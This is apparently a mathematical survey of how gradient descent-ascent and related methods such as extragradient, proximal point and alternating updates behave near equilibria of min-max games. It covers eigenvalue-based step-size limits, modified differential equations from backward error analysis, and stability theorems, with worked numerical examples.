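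According to their paper, the permitted step falls as the inverse square of q/p. That is right if the real part p stays fixed while the imaginary part q grows, as in the two games above. If instead the interaction stays fixed and the curvature shrinks, the factor 1/p grows, and the limit is about 2p/q², which falls only in proportion to p. The number of updates still grows as (q/p)².

### When different eigenvalues set the limit and the speed

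With several eigenvalues, all of them share one step, and the one that limits the step may not be the one that makes convergence slow. Take

f = ½x₁² + 10x₁y − ½y² + 0.005x₂²,

in which the first player controls x₁ and x₂ and the second controls y. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, from x₁ and y, and 0.01, from x₂. On its own the complex pair would come ten times closer in about 460 updates. The real eigenvalue would need a single update with η = 100.

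They do much worse with a common step size. The pair diverges unless η is below 2/101 ≈ 0.0198, and at steps that small x₂ hardly moves. The fastest common step is about 0.0196, at which the multiplier for x₂ is 0.9998 and reducing its distance from equilibrium tenfold takes about 11,700 updates. This step leaves little margin because it is within one per cent of the limit. If the interaction coefficient rises from 10 to 10.1, the limit drops to 0.0194 and the updates diverge at the same step.

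Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, prove that the best step always lies between half the limit and the limit. The lower end follows from the quadratic above. Each multiplier shrinks as η rises towards its own best value p/|λ|², which is never below half the common limit, so increasing η up to that half improves every multiplier. Beyond it, some get worse while others still improve. At the optimum, either the slowest eigenvalue has reached its own best step, or two eigenvalues tie for slowest, and a larger step would make one worse and a smaller step the other. In the example, 1 ± 10i and 0.01 tie.

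In minimisation, the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, determines how slow convergence is at the best step size. Gidel and colleagues say that the condition number does not extend simply to games, where the important quantity seems to be the real part of 1/λ for each eigenvalue λ. This equals p/|λ|², where p is the real part of λ, and the limit on the step size is twice its smallest value across the eigenvalues.

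Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum*, turn this into bounds on the best possible speed. Write H for half the limit, p_min for the smallest real part of any eigenvalue, and ρ for the spectral radius of the update Jacobian. If all real parts are positive, then

- at η = H, ρ² ≤ 1 − H·p_min
- at every η, ρ² ≥ 1 − 4H·p_min

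One bound follows from taking η = H. The outward term η²|λ|² is then at most half of the pull 2ηp for every eigenvalue, which leaves a net pull of at least H·p_min. The other bound holds because a useful η is at most 2H. Even with no outward term, the squared distance for the eigenvalue with real part p_min falls by at most 2η·p_min ≤ 4H·p_min.

So the product H·p_min determines the number of updates to within a factor of about four. In the example, the product is about 0.0001, so getting ten times closer to the equilibrium at the best step size takes between roughly 11,600 and 46,500 updates. The actual number is near the lower bound. The bounds also show that H and p_min can come from different eigenvalues.

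A cruder estimate replaces |λ| by L, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, and p by p_min. Wang and Chizat list the resulting bound, ρ² ≤ 1 − 2η·p_min + η²L², which guarantees convergence for η < 2p_min/L². In the example this threshold is 0.0002, one hundredth of the true limit, because the bound combines the small real part of one eigenvalue with the large absolute value of another.

### A safe step from the curvatures

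For large games, finding every eigenvalue of M takes a lot of computation, but bounds on M's blocks are easier to get. Chasnov and colleagues prove that in a min-max game, the real parts of the complex eigenvalues lie between the average of the two players' smallest curvatures and the average of their largest. The imaginary parts are at most the largest singular value of the mixed block ∇²xy f, which measures the strongest interaction between the players. Real eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest curvature of either player.

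Suppose the first player's curvatures are between 0.5 and 1, the second's are between 0.1 and 1, and the strongest interaction is 5. The complex eigenvalues then have real part between 0.3 and 1 and imaginary part at most 5 in absolute value. The smallest step limit in that range is 0.6/25.09 ≈ 0.0239, at 0.3 ± 5i. Real eigenvalues can't exceed 1, so they allow any step below 2. Any η below 0.0239 is therefore safe for every game that meets these bounds.

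The average in this result means that one player's curvature can make up for the other's lack of it. Azizian and colleagues find the same for the speed of GDA when interaction is strong compared with the differences in curvature, under a technical condition that some of the blocks of M commute. If c₁ and c₂ are the players' smallest curvatures, C₁ and C₂ their largest, and σ the strongest interaction, then at η = H

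ρ² ≤ 1 − (c₁ + c₂)²/(4(σ² + C₁C₂)).

The bound remains below 1 when c₂ = 0. But neither result gives a guarantee when c₁ and c₂ are both zero, meaning each player has at least one flat direction. This case is more realistic for models with many parameters.

### Curvature in a few directions is usually enough

Wang and Chizat show that flat directions usually do not prevent stability. They consider a local Nash equilibrium of a min-max game where M is invertible. The potential part S then has no negative eigenvalues but may have many zero ones. They prove that all eigenvalues of M have positive real part exactly when S sends no eigenvector of the interaction part A to zero.

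The proof uses the identity Re λ = v\*Sv, where v is a unit eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ. Since S has no negative eigenvalues, Re λ can be zero only if Sv = 0. Then Mv = Av, so v is an eigenvector of A in the kernel of S. Conversely, any eigenvector of A in the kernel of S is also an eigenvector of M with the same eigenvalue, which is imaginary because all eigenvalues of A are.

A alone rotates displacements in a set of planes. The condition requires S to have curvature in at least one direction in each plane. A displacement that starts in a flat direction soon rotates into a curved one, where it shrinks, so the flow spirals inwards.

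A small example has two numbers per player and curvature in x₁ only. Compare

f = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + 0.05x₁²

with the same payoff plus the term x₁y₂. In the original game, x₂ and y₂ interact only with each other and neither has curvature. They rotate forever under the flow, the eigenvalues ±i remain, and GDA diverges at every step size. Adding x₁y₂ couples the second pair to x₁, and the eigenvalues become approximately 0.036 ± 1.617i and 0.014 ± 0.618i. All real parts are now positive, although three of the four coordinates have no curvature of their own. GDA converges for η below about 0.0277, a limit that the faster rotation sets, while the slower rotation has the weaker pull. At the best step, 0.020, a tenfold approach takes about 11,500 updates.

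The game without the extra term is an exception. Wang and Chizat prove that for any fixed nonzero S, the condition holds with probability 1 if the mixed block is drawn at random, independently of S, from a distribution with a density. This is what they mean by saying that partial curvature "generically suffices".

The requirement that M be invertible excludes some games. Suppose the first player controls three numbers and the second only one, and the only curvature is in one direction of the first player's space. The second player's number can interact with only one direction of that space, so at least one direction has neither curvature nor interaction, and M has a zero eigenvalue whatever the mixed block is. When one player has many more parameters than the other, that player needs curvature in at least as many directions as it has extra parameters.

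A positive real part can also be tiny. Wang and Chizat estimate its size when curvature is weak, writing M = A + αS with α small, and assuming that the players have equally many parameters and that the mixed block is invertible with distinct singular values. Each singular value σⱼ then gives a pair of eigenvalues with imaginary parts near ±σⱼ and real part approximately αsⱼ, where

sⱼ = ½(uⱼ·Quⱼ + vⱼ·Rvⱼ).

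Here Q and R are the two players' blocks of S, and uⱼ and vⱼ are the left and right singular vectors for σⱼ. So sⱼ is the average curvature along a displacement as it rotates in plane j.

If the singular vectors point in random directions and many directions have similar curvature, even the smallest sⱼ is comparable to the average eigenvalue of S. The smallest curvature sets the rate in minimisation, so games are more favourable in this case. If only r directions are curved, the smallest sⱼ can be much smaller. With n parameters per player, Wang and Chizat prove that it is on average at least of order n^(−1−2/r), and their numerical tests suggest that this is its actual order. For a single curved direction that is n⁻³, or about one in a million for n = 100, so the equilibrium attracts the flow, but too slowly to be of much use in practice.

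Adding parameters can add curvature. Wang and Chizat apply this to games in which each player chooses a probability distribution over a continuous range of moves, and the equilibrium puts weight on only a few moves. If both players know those moves and adjust only their probabilities, the game is bilinear and S is zero. If they also adjust the moves, the game gains curvature. This made the real part of every eigenvalue positive for all the random payoffs Wang and Chizat tried, but they also constructed payoffs for which it does not.

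### How the limit shrinks with the curvature

In the same weak-curvature setting, Wang and Chizat compare three methods. In alternating GDA, the second player responds to the first player's new position. In extragradient, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply those gradients from the original position. The formulas below give the squared absolute value of the multiplier for pair j. They omit terms of order ηα³ and η²α², and also terms of order η³ for the last two methods. The numbers are exact values for the second running example with a = 0.1 and b = 1, where αsⱼ is 0.1 and σⱼ is 1.

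| Method | Squared multiplier, approximately | At η = 0.1 | At η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 − 2ηαsⱼ + η²σⱼ² | 0.990 | 1.0004 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 − 2ηαsⱼ | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Extragradient | 1 − 2ηαsⱼ − η²σⱼ² | 0.970 | 0.921 |

All three methods have the same pull, 2ηαsⱼ, because they follow the same flow as η goes to zero. They differ in the η² term that the rotation contributes. This term pushes outwards in simultaneous GDA, vanishes in alternating GDA and pulls inwards in extragradient.

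Setting the expression for simultaneous GDA below 1 gives

η < 2αsⱼ/σⱼ² for every j.

The step-size limit is proportional to α, so halving every curvature while leaving the interaction unchanged halves the limit. It also halves the rate of convergence per unit of time, so the number of updates needed quadruples, while the time the continuous flow needs only doubles. In the four-parameter example with the x₁y₂ term, cutting the curvature of x₁ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 0.0277 to about 0.0028 and raises the number of updates needed to get ten times closer to the equilibrium from 11,500 to more than a million.

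For the other two methods, the largest stable step is not proportional to α. In extragradient, the η² term pulls the iterates inwards even at α = 0, so the method converges with a small enough fixed η however weak the curvature is. In alternating GDA, the inward pull from the curvature has to outweigh only the omitted terms. The omitted terms of order η³ still allow steps of order √α, which is far larger than α when α is small.

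## Can a corrected differential equation predict what the discrete updates do?

The gradient flow does not depend on the step size η, but adding terms that do can bring its solution closer to the iterates. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis, finds these terms by looking for a nearby equation that the iterates solve almost exactly. Ordinary error analysis instead measures how far the iterates are from the solution of the original equation.

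### Matching one update to a flow

Write the modified flow with unknown corrections f₁, f₂ and so on:

dz/dt = −F(z) + ηf₁(z) + η²f₂(z) + …

Now start it at the current position z, run it for a time η, and expand the result in powers of η. The velocity at the start is −F + ηf₁, to this order. For the acceleration, the chain rule gives −∇F·(dz/dt), which is ∇F·F plus terms of order η. (∇F is the matrix of derivatives of F, equal to M at the fixed point.) Together,

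z(η) = z − ηF + η²(f₁ + ½∇F·F) + terms of order η³.

A GDA update is exactly z − ηF, so the bracket has to vanish. This fixes f₁ = −½∇F·F, and the modified flow is

dz/dt = −F − (η/2)∇F·F.

The corrected equation's error over one GDA update is of order η³, compared with η² for the gradient flow. Matching the η³ terms gives f₂ = −⅓(∇F)²F plus a term with second derivatives of F that is zero when the losses are quadratic. The same procedure can give corrections of any order.

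For f = xy, ∇F·F = −z, so the correction adds an outward term, (η/2)z. The modified flow still rotates at one radian per unit of time, but its distance from the origin grows like e^(ηt/2). With η = 0.1, this distance grows by a factor of 1.005013 over one update, close to GDA's factor of √1.01 = 1.004988. The uncorrected gradient flow circles forever in this game, but adding this one correction is enough to predict that GDA spirals outward.

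### One gradient flow, several corrections

Lu's framework extends this to any smooth update rule that leaves z unchanged when the step size s is zero. A method's "O(sʳ)-resolution" equation is a differential equation with correction terms up to sʳ, whose solution matches one update of the method with an error smaller than order sʳ⁺¹. Lu proves that each method has exactly one such equation for each r, and gives a recursion for its terms.

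The framework helps most with methods that have the same gradient flow. Besides GDA, Lu studies extragradient and the proximal point method, whose update zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(zₖ₊₁) uses the gradient at the point where the update will land. Taking the gradient further along the path adds η²∇F·F to the update, to leading order. Backward error analysis then subtracts half of it, as for GDA, and the result for both methods is

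dz/dt = −F + (η/2)∇F·F.

This is the GDA correction with its sign reversed. On f = xy it pulls inwards, and distances shrink like e^(−ηt/2).

Lu plots all three methods on this game from (1, 1) with step 0.3. GDA spirals out, the other two spiral in, and the gradient flow keeps circling. After twenty updates, GDA is 2.37 times as far out as it started, and its modified flow is 2.46 times as far out. The two convergent methods also differ slightly in the plots, and the first correction cannot explain this because it is the same for both. The proximal point method turns by 16.7 degrees per update and extragradient by 18.2, compared with 17.2 for the gradient flow. The η² terms explain the difference because they slow the rotation for the proximal point method and speed it up for extragradient.

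By contrast, Lu's plot for the running example, ½x² + 2xy − ½y² (eigenvalues 1 ± 2i), shows all three methods approaching the equilibrium along similar paths at step 0.1. The gradient flow already shrinks displacements at rate 1, and the correction only changes that rate to 0.85 for GDA and 1.15 for the other two. So the correction determines whether the methods converge when the gradient flow shrinks displacements slowly or not at all, and otherwise only changes the speed, provided the step is small.

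Lu also turns the correction into an algorithm, the Jacobian method, which drops −F and keeps only the term that pointed inwards: zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + η∇F·F. On f = xy, this multiplies z by 1 − η and goes straight to the origin. But the method depends on the rotation. Farzin, Pun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability Connection Between Discrete-Time Algorithms and Their Resolution ODEs*, point out that it diverges on x² − y², an easy game in which the players do not interact, because each update multiplies z by 1 + 4η.

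A different construction keeps the acceleration in the equation. Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, replace zₖ₊₁ − zₖ by η(dz/dt) + (η²/2)(d²z/dt²) and divide by η. For GDA this gives

(η/2)·d²z/dt² + dz/dt = −F(z).

Solving the equation now requires a starting velocity as well as a starting position, although GDA has no velocity. The extra motion this allows decays at a rate of about 2/η, and the remaining motion agrees with Lu's equation up to the first correction.

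On bilinear games with a full-rank matrix, the high-resolution equation for GDA diverges at every step size. The equations for extragradient, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (which reuses the previous gradient) and two versions of lookahead (which runs a few GDA updates and then goes part of the way back) converge at every step size. However, Chavdarova and colleagues note that the discrete versions of these methods converge only when the step size is small enough. For example, extragradient on f = xy diverges when η exceeds 1.

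Their strongest result concerns monotone problems, in which (z − z′)·(F(z) − F(z′)) is never negative. This class includes all convex-concave games. They prove that the optimistic method's equation converges on all monotone problems, with ‖F‖ falling at least as fast as 1/√t. They needed a separate proof for the discrete method. It uses ideas from the continuous proof and requires a step of at most 1/(16L), where L bounds how fast F can change.

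### What the correction does to each player

In a min-max game, the GDA correction amounts to a change of payoff. Rosca and colleagues showed in 2021 that when both players use the step η, GDA on f follows the gradient flow of

f̃ = f + (η/4)‖∇ₓf‖² − (η/4)‖∇ᵧf‖²,

with an error of order η³ per update. The first player still minimises f̃ and the second still maximises it, so the game remains zero-sum.

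Among the terms added for each player is one that Rosca and colleagues call the self term. It contains the player's own gradient and drives the player towards places where that gradient is small. The interaction term contains the opponent's gradient and drives the player towards places where the opponent's gradient is large. Ordinary minimisation has only a self term, which Barrett and Dherin had already identified as an implicit bias towards flat regions of the loss.

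For f = xy, the modified payoff is xy + (η/4)(y² − x²). Each player's loss now curves downwards in that player's own number, with curvature −η/2, so both players move away from the origin. The other running example shows the two effects competing. With f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y², each player's curvature changes from a to

a + (η/2)a² − (η/2)b².

The self term adds curvature and the interaction term reduces it, so if a is small compared with b, the curvature stays positive only for η below about 2a/b². Lu finds the same scaling for games with many parameters, where the players' curvature must outweigh the step size times the square of the interaction.

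Since the size of the interaction terms is known, one can also cancel them by adding (η/4)‖∇ᵧf‖² to the first player's loss and (η/4)‖∇ₓf‖² to the second's. For the Dirac-GAN, Rosca and colleagues prove that the modified flow converges if the coefficients are larger than η/4. At exactly η/4, some divergence remains. On f = xy, each GDA update then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η⁴/4, compared with 1 + η² without the penalties. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 55,000 updates instead of 139. The remaining growth comes from the terms that the first correction leaves out.

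Their example of drift destabilising an equilibrium is equivalent to the payoff 0.045(x² + y²) − xy with step size 0.2. The original flow has eigenvalues of about ±0.996i, so it circles the equilibrium rather than converging as they describe, and the drift destabilises an equilibrium that was only neutrally stable. For drift to reverse stability, the original flow must converge, which here requires eigenvalues with a positive real part. With eigenvalues 0.1 ± i and η = 0.25, the gradient flow converges while GDA and its modified flow both spiral out.

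The formulas above assume equal step sizes. When they are unequal, the 2021 paper runs each player's flow for a different length of time. Rosca's thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, compares this with multiplying each player's part of F by its speed and running all the flows for the same length of time. Both versions match one update equally well, but they have different corrections and can give different stability results. The second is safer for an eigenvalue test because running the flow for longer corresponds to repeating the update only in that version.

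### Checking the predicted step limit

The previous section gave the exact limit on the GDA step, η < 2p/(p² + q²) for every eigenvalue p ± iq of M, so the corrected equations can be tested against it. Near a fixed point, the first correction replaces M by M + (η/2)M². Each eigenvalue λ becomes λ + ηλ²/2, whose real part is

p + (η/2)(p² − q²).

When |q| is larger than p, the real part is positive for η < 2p/(q² − p²). This bound differs from the exact one only in the sign of p². When |q| is p or less, the real part is positive at every η, so the modified flow gives no upper limit on the step size. The same calculation for the high-resolution equation of Chavdarova and colleagues gives η < 2p/q².

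| Eigenvalues of M | One correction | Two corrections | High-resolution equation | Exact limit for GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ± i | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| 1 ± 2i | 0.667 | 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 ± i | no limit | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | 2.00 |

For 0.1 ± i, all three predictions are within about two per cent. For 1 ± 2i they are poor, and at η = 0.5 the modified flow with the first correction converges while GDA diverges. A second correction helps for 1 ± 2i but makes little difference for 0.1 ± i, where its prediction is too low by almost as much as the first correction's was too high.

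This is because the corrections form a series in powers of ηλ. At the exact stability limit, η|λ| equals 2p/|λ|, which is 0.2 for eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, 0.89 for 1 ± 2i and 2 for a real eigenvalue. A few terms are therefore enough when rotation dominates, but at the limit the series converges only if |q| is more than √3 times p.

For real eigenvalues, no number of correction terms lets the differential equation predict instability. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this for ordinary minimisation. At a minimum, every term of the series pulls inwards, so every truncation predicts convergence whatever the step size. Gradient descent also jumps back and forth across the minimum when the step size is between 1/λ and 2/λ. A flow on a line cannot reproduce this, because it would have to pass through the fixed point, where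 it stops.

### Summing the whole series

The terms that contain only F and its first derivatives follow a simple pattern. The one with ηⁿ is −(∇F)ⁿF/(n + 1), and these are the coefficients of a logarithm. Rosca, Wu and colleagues replace the series by its sum and call the result the principal flow. They derived it for a single loss, and Rosca's thesis extends it to games. At a fixed point its eigenvalues are

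log(1 − ηλ)/η,

where a negative real part now means attraction, because the minus sign of the flow is included. Over a time η, the principal flow multiplies a displacement by e^(log(1 − ηλ)) = 1 − ηλ, which is exactly GDA's multiplier. The real part of the eigenvalue is ln|1 − ηλ|/η, negative when |1 − ηλ| is below 1. The thesis solves this for η and recovers the exact limit that Mescheder and colleagues had found in discrete time.

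That agreement is not independent evidence for the limit, because exponentiating the logarithm of the multiplier always returns the multiplier. The principal flow also provides a differential equation that applies away from the fixed point, though only approximately. It omits every term with second or higher derivatives of F, so it is exact only for quadratic losses. On the "banana function", a standard two-parameter test for optimisers, Rosca, Wu and colleagues found that with large steps the flow stops following gradient descent closely over many updates. Adding the first omitted term restored the general shape of the path.

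The logarithm log(1 − ηλ) also extends the series to η|λ| > 1, where the series diverges. If λ is real and larger than 1/η, the logarithm is complex. For example, on the loss z²/2 with step 1.5, each update multiplies z by −0.5. Since log(−0.5) is about −0.69 + 3.14i, the principal flow leaves the real line, goes around the minimum in the complex plane, and is real again at the next iterate. For losses that are not quadratic, it may not return to the real line. In a test on a small network, the principal flow was the most accurate of the flows over a few updates, but its error built up when the largest curvature was above 2/η. For a complex pair λ = p ± iq, the flow stays real because the two logarithms are also conjugates.

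Lu conjectured that under suitable conditions the full series, with all its higher derivatives, converges for small steps and reproduces the updates exactly. This holds for linear F as long as η|λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue λ. Rosca, Wu and colleagues state that for nonlinear F the series usually diverges and is useful only when cut off after a few terms, which is the standard view in numerical analysis.

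### When does the flow's stability carry over?

Even if a modified flow converges, a theorem is needed to conclude anything about the updates. Farzin and colleagues give a general one for an update and a flow that are both smooth, share a fixed point, and may both depend on the step size η. It requires one update to match the flow over a time η up to an error of order ηʳ, with r at least 2. Under these conditions, if the fixed point is exponentially stable for the flow, it is also exponentially stable for the update at every small enough η.

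The proof uses a Lyapunov function V for the flow. V is comparable to |u|², the squared distance from the fixed point, and decreases along the flow at a rate of at least c₃|u|². One update therefore changes V by at most −c₃η|u|², plus errors of order η². When η is small enough, the decrease outweighs the errors, so V falls at every update. This argument needs c₃ to stay fixed as η shrinks, but c₃ may depend on η if the flow does.

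The game f = xy shows that this gap matters. Let the update be GDA, and let the flow be that of the proximal point method, dz/dt = −F − (η/2)z. Solutions of the flow approach the origin like e^(−ηt/2), so the origin is exponentially stable for every positive η. Over a time η, the flow takes z to z − ηF − η²z, up to order η³, which is within order η² of the GDA update. All the stated conditions hold with r = 2, yet GDA diverges at every step size. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1 from the origin, one GDA update increases the distance to 1.005, while the flow reduces it to 0.995 over time η. Along the flow, V = |z|² falls at the rate η|z|², so c₃ is η. The decrease over one update is therefore about η²|z|², the same order as the error it must outweigh.

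The theorem is therefore too strong unless one reads "exponentially stable" as requiring a decay rate that does not depend on the step. Lu's earlier theorem avoids this problem by letting the decay rate ρ depend on the step s and requiring the error of one update to be small compared with s·ρ(s), which is roughly the fraction by which the flow shrinks the distance to the solution in time s. It also requires the error to shrink in proportion to the distance between z and the solution, since a fixed error, however small, would prevent convergence to the solution.

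The proximal point method satisfies Lu's condition on f = xy when paired with its own modified flow, because the gain per update is of order s² and the error is only of order s³. Extragradient satisfies it for the same reason. Farzin and colleagues apply their theorem to pairs of this kind, so their conclusions for these two methods stand. With a small enough step, both methods converge locally to every saddle point where the matrix of second derivatives of f is invertible. The theorem does not determine how small the step must be.

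### Fixed points where the linear test is silent

Farzin and colleagues also consider saddle points where that matrix is singular (not invertible). M then has a zero eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue test is inconclusive. A second theorem extends the first to asymptotic stability without an exponential rate, and to whole sets of fixed points. In one example, the payoff is zero on the unit disc and turns into x² − y² further out, so the flow approaches the disc rather than any particular point.

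Another is f = x² − y⁴. Along the gradient flow, the squared distance from the origin falls at the rate 4x² + 8y⁴, so the flow converges, though slowly in y. They conclude that GDA converges for small steps, which one can check directly. The update multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 − 4ηy², so x and y both go to zero if η is below 1 and y starts close enough to 0.

The second theorem also fails as a general rule. In the earlier game f = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, the gradient flow converges to the origin, but GDA does not at any constant step size. GDA fails because the flow's pull is too weak near the origin. A shrinking rate is not the cause, because this flow does not depend on η. In one update, the pull reduces the squared distance to the origin by about 2η(x⁴ + y⁴), while the finite step adds about η²(x² + y²), which is always larger close enough to the origin.

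The payoff x² − y⁴ avoids this because a finite step adds η²‖F‖² to the squared distance from the fixed point, and F is tiny in the flat direction. There, the step adds 16η²y⁶, while the pull toward the fixed point subtracts 8ηy⁴. In general, if the flow converges without an exponential rate, the updates are guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the fixed point, whose size goes to zero with η. Farzin and colleagues cite earlier results of this weaker kind and set out to improve on them.

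For the game with fourth powers, the first correction correctly predicts how GDA behaves. Near the origin, it adds η(x² + y²) to the rate of change of the squared distance, so the modified flow moves outward. Further out, the inward pull of the fourth-power terms is stronger. The two effects balance at the distance estimated earlier for the GDA iterates.

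## Does it matter whether players update together, in turn or at different speeds?

The gradient flow has no order of play, because both players move continuously. A program has to choose one. Simultaneous GDA moves both players at once. In alternating GDA, the second player computes its gradient at the first player's new position:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇ₓf(xₖ, yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η∇ᵧf(xₖ₊₁, yₖ)

Simultaneous and alternating updates have the same gradient flow, since they differ only by terms of order η² per update, where η is the step size. Alternation uses less memory because the program can overwrite the first player's old parameters immediately.

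### Taking turns in the game f = xy

Write x′ and y′ for the new positions. On f = xy, the first player moves to x′ = x − ηy and the second to y′ = y + ηx′ = ηx + (1 − η²)y. One update therefore multiplies (x, y) by the matrix

```
[ 1      −η    ]
[ η    1 − η²  ]
```

The matrix for alternating GDA has determinant (1 − η²) + η² = 1, so it preserves areas, whereas the matrix for simultaneous GDA has determinant 1 + η² and expands them. The alternating matrix has trace 2 − η², which lies between −2 and 2 when η is below 2, so its two multipliers are complex conjugates. Their product is the determinant, so each has absolute value 1, and the iterates stay bounded without converging.

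They stay on a fixed curve because x² − ηxy + y² never changes. Its old value is x(x − ηy) + y² = xx′ + y². Its new value is x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y. Since y′ = y + ηx′, the new value equals x′(x′ + ηy) + y², which is also xx′ + y².

For η below 2, the curve is an ellipse whose long axis is √((2 + η)/(2 − η)) times its short axis. With η = 0.1 the ratio is 1.05, and the path looks like the flow's circle. With η = 1 the ratio is 1.73, and the iterates from (1, 0) go through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1) before returning to (1, 0). After six updates with the same step size, simultaneous GDA would be at eight times its starting distance from the origin.

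Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove the general version. In a bilinear game x·By where the players use steps α and β, alternating GDA conserves

‖x‖²/α + ‖y‖²/β − x·By,

and the iterates stay bounded if √(αβ) is below 2/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of B. They state the bound as "at most", but the inequality has to be strict. On f = xy with η = 2, the iterates from (1, 0) go to (1, 2), (−3, −4) and (5, 6), and keep growing.

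### Alternation as a symplectic method

The flow of f = xy is also the motion of a frictionless spring, with x as the position and y as the momentum, up to signs and units. Its energy is proportional to x² + y². Euler's method adds energy at every step, so physicists avoid it for orbits and oscillations and use symplectic methods instead. These preserve a geometric structure of such systems, and therefore areas or volumes. Alternating GDA on a bilinear game is the simplest of these methods, symplectic Euler, which updates the position with the old momentum and then the momentum with the new position.

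Each half of the update is a shear, so it preserves area. When only x moves, each horizontal line slides sideways by −ηy, an amount that depends only on its height. When only y moves, each vertical line slides up or down by an amount that depends only on its x-coordinate.

In general, a symplectic method with a small step nearly conserves the energy for a time that grows exponentially in 1/η. Bailey and colleagues show that in bilinear games the conservation law above holds exactly and for all time. Because the updates preserve volume and the iterates stay bounded, Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that, from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began infinitely often.

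The players' average positions converge even though the players never settle. Summing the first player's updates on f = xy gives x_T − x₀ = −η(y₀ + … + y_{T−1}). The left side is bounded, so the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the same argument works for x.

Bailey and colleagues also study regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by playing one fixed strategy u throughout. They count each player's payoff twice per round, once before and once after its own move. Suppose a player who maximises a payoff x·g moves from x to x′ = x + ηg. Then

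‖x′‖² − ‖x‖² = (x′ − x)·(x′ + x) = η(x·g + x′·g),

which is η times the payoff from both encounters. Summed over all rounds, the left side cancels except for its first and last terms. The player's regret is therefore at most ‖x₀ − u‖²/η, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does. In simultaneous play only x·g counts, and a term (η/2)‖g‖² is left over in every round. The usual guarantees there let regret grow like the square root of the number of rounds. The comparison flatters alternation a little, because half of the player's payoff comes from a strategy it chose after seeing the opponent's.

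### How errors in the starting point grow

Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, consider an observer who knows the update rule exactly but the starting point only roughly. They prove that in unconstrained bilinear games the variance of the players' strategies grows exponentially under Euler steps but stays bounded under symplectic steps, as it does in continuous time.

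Suppose f = xy and the errors in x and y are independent and equally large. Simultaneous GDA multiplies their variance by 1 + η² at each update, so with η = 0.1 the variance is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 updates. Under alternating GDA with the same step size, it never rises more than about 11% above its initial value. But simultaneous GDA also moves the players away from the origin at the same rate as the error grows, so the error stays a constant fraction of their distance from the origin. The exponential growth of uncertainty in this game is therefore part of the outward spiral and not a sign of chaos.

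Whether the variance stays bounded also depends on which quantity the observer tracks. The variance of a player's cumulative strategy (the sum of its past positions) can grow quadratically in time even under symplectic steps. This happens when the game has many equilibria, because the average strategy then converges to a different equilibrium for each starting point.

Area preservation alone does not make play predictable either. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues started 400 copies of rock-paper-scissors from nearly the same strategies and had the players take turns updating with multiplicative weights, a rule that adjusts probabilities by multiplying them. The strategies ended up scattered over the whole range, with 400 times the original variance. They also prove that the differential entropy, which measures the volume of the uncertainty, stays constant for this rule in suitable coordinates.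 The two results are compatible because a region can stretch into a long, thin thread without changing volume.

### Rates when the players have curvature

Once players have curvature of their own, volumes shrink under alternating GDA. The determinant of its update Jacobian is

det(I − η∇²ₓₓf) · det(I + η∇²ᵧᵧf),

which doesn't contain the interaction at all. In the second running example, f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y², this is (1 − ηa)². As long as the multipliers are complex, each has absolute value 1 − ηa, as if the players did not interact. For simultaneous GDA the squared absolute value is (1 − ηa)² + η²b². The missing η²b² is the outward push that Wang and Chizat's comparison also found to vanish.

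The interaction still limits the step, because a large enough b makes the multipliers real and eventually pushes one of them below −1. The trace and determinant conditions put the limit at

η < 2/(a + |b|),

compared with 2a/(a² + b²) for simultaneous GDA. As a goes to zero, the simultaneous limit vanishes and the alternating one tends to 2/|b|. The table compares the two methods, each at half its own limit. For simultaneous GDA that is the best step.

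| Eigenvalues of M | Limit, simultaneous | Limit, alternating | Updates for a tenfold approach, simultaneous | The same, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ± 2i | 0.400 | 0.667 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.1 ± i | 0.198 | 1.82 | about 460 | 24 |
| 0.1 ± 10i | 0.0020 | 0.198 | about 46,000 | 231 |

When b is much larger than a, alternating GDA needs about 2.3(b/a) updates, whereas for simultaneous GDA the number grows with the square of b/a.

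GDA can converge even when only one player has curvature. On f = 10xy − y², where only the second player does, the step size limit is 0.02 for simultaneous GDA and 0.18 for alternating GDA.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, prove that this quadratic gap holds generally in strongly convex-concave games, where each player's loss has curvature of at least μ > 0 in that player's own parameters. Let L bound both the curvatures and the interaction between players, and let κ = L/μ be the condition number.

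- Simultaneous GDA with η = μ/(2L²) has spectral radius below 1 − 1/(4κ²).
- Alternating GDA with η = 1/(2L) has spectral radius at most 1 − 1/(2κ).

For κ = 100, these bounds give about 92,000 and 460 updates to get ten times closer to the equilibrium. Even without interaction between the players, the number of updates needed is proportional to κ in the worst case, so under alternating GDA the interaction increases that number by at most a constant factor.

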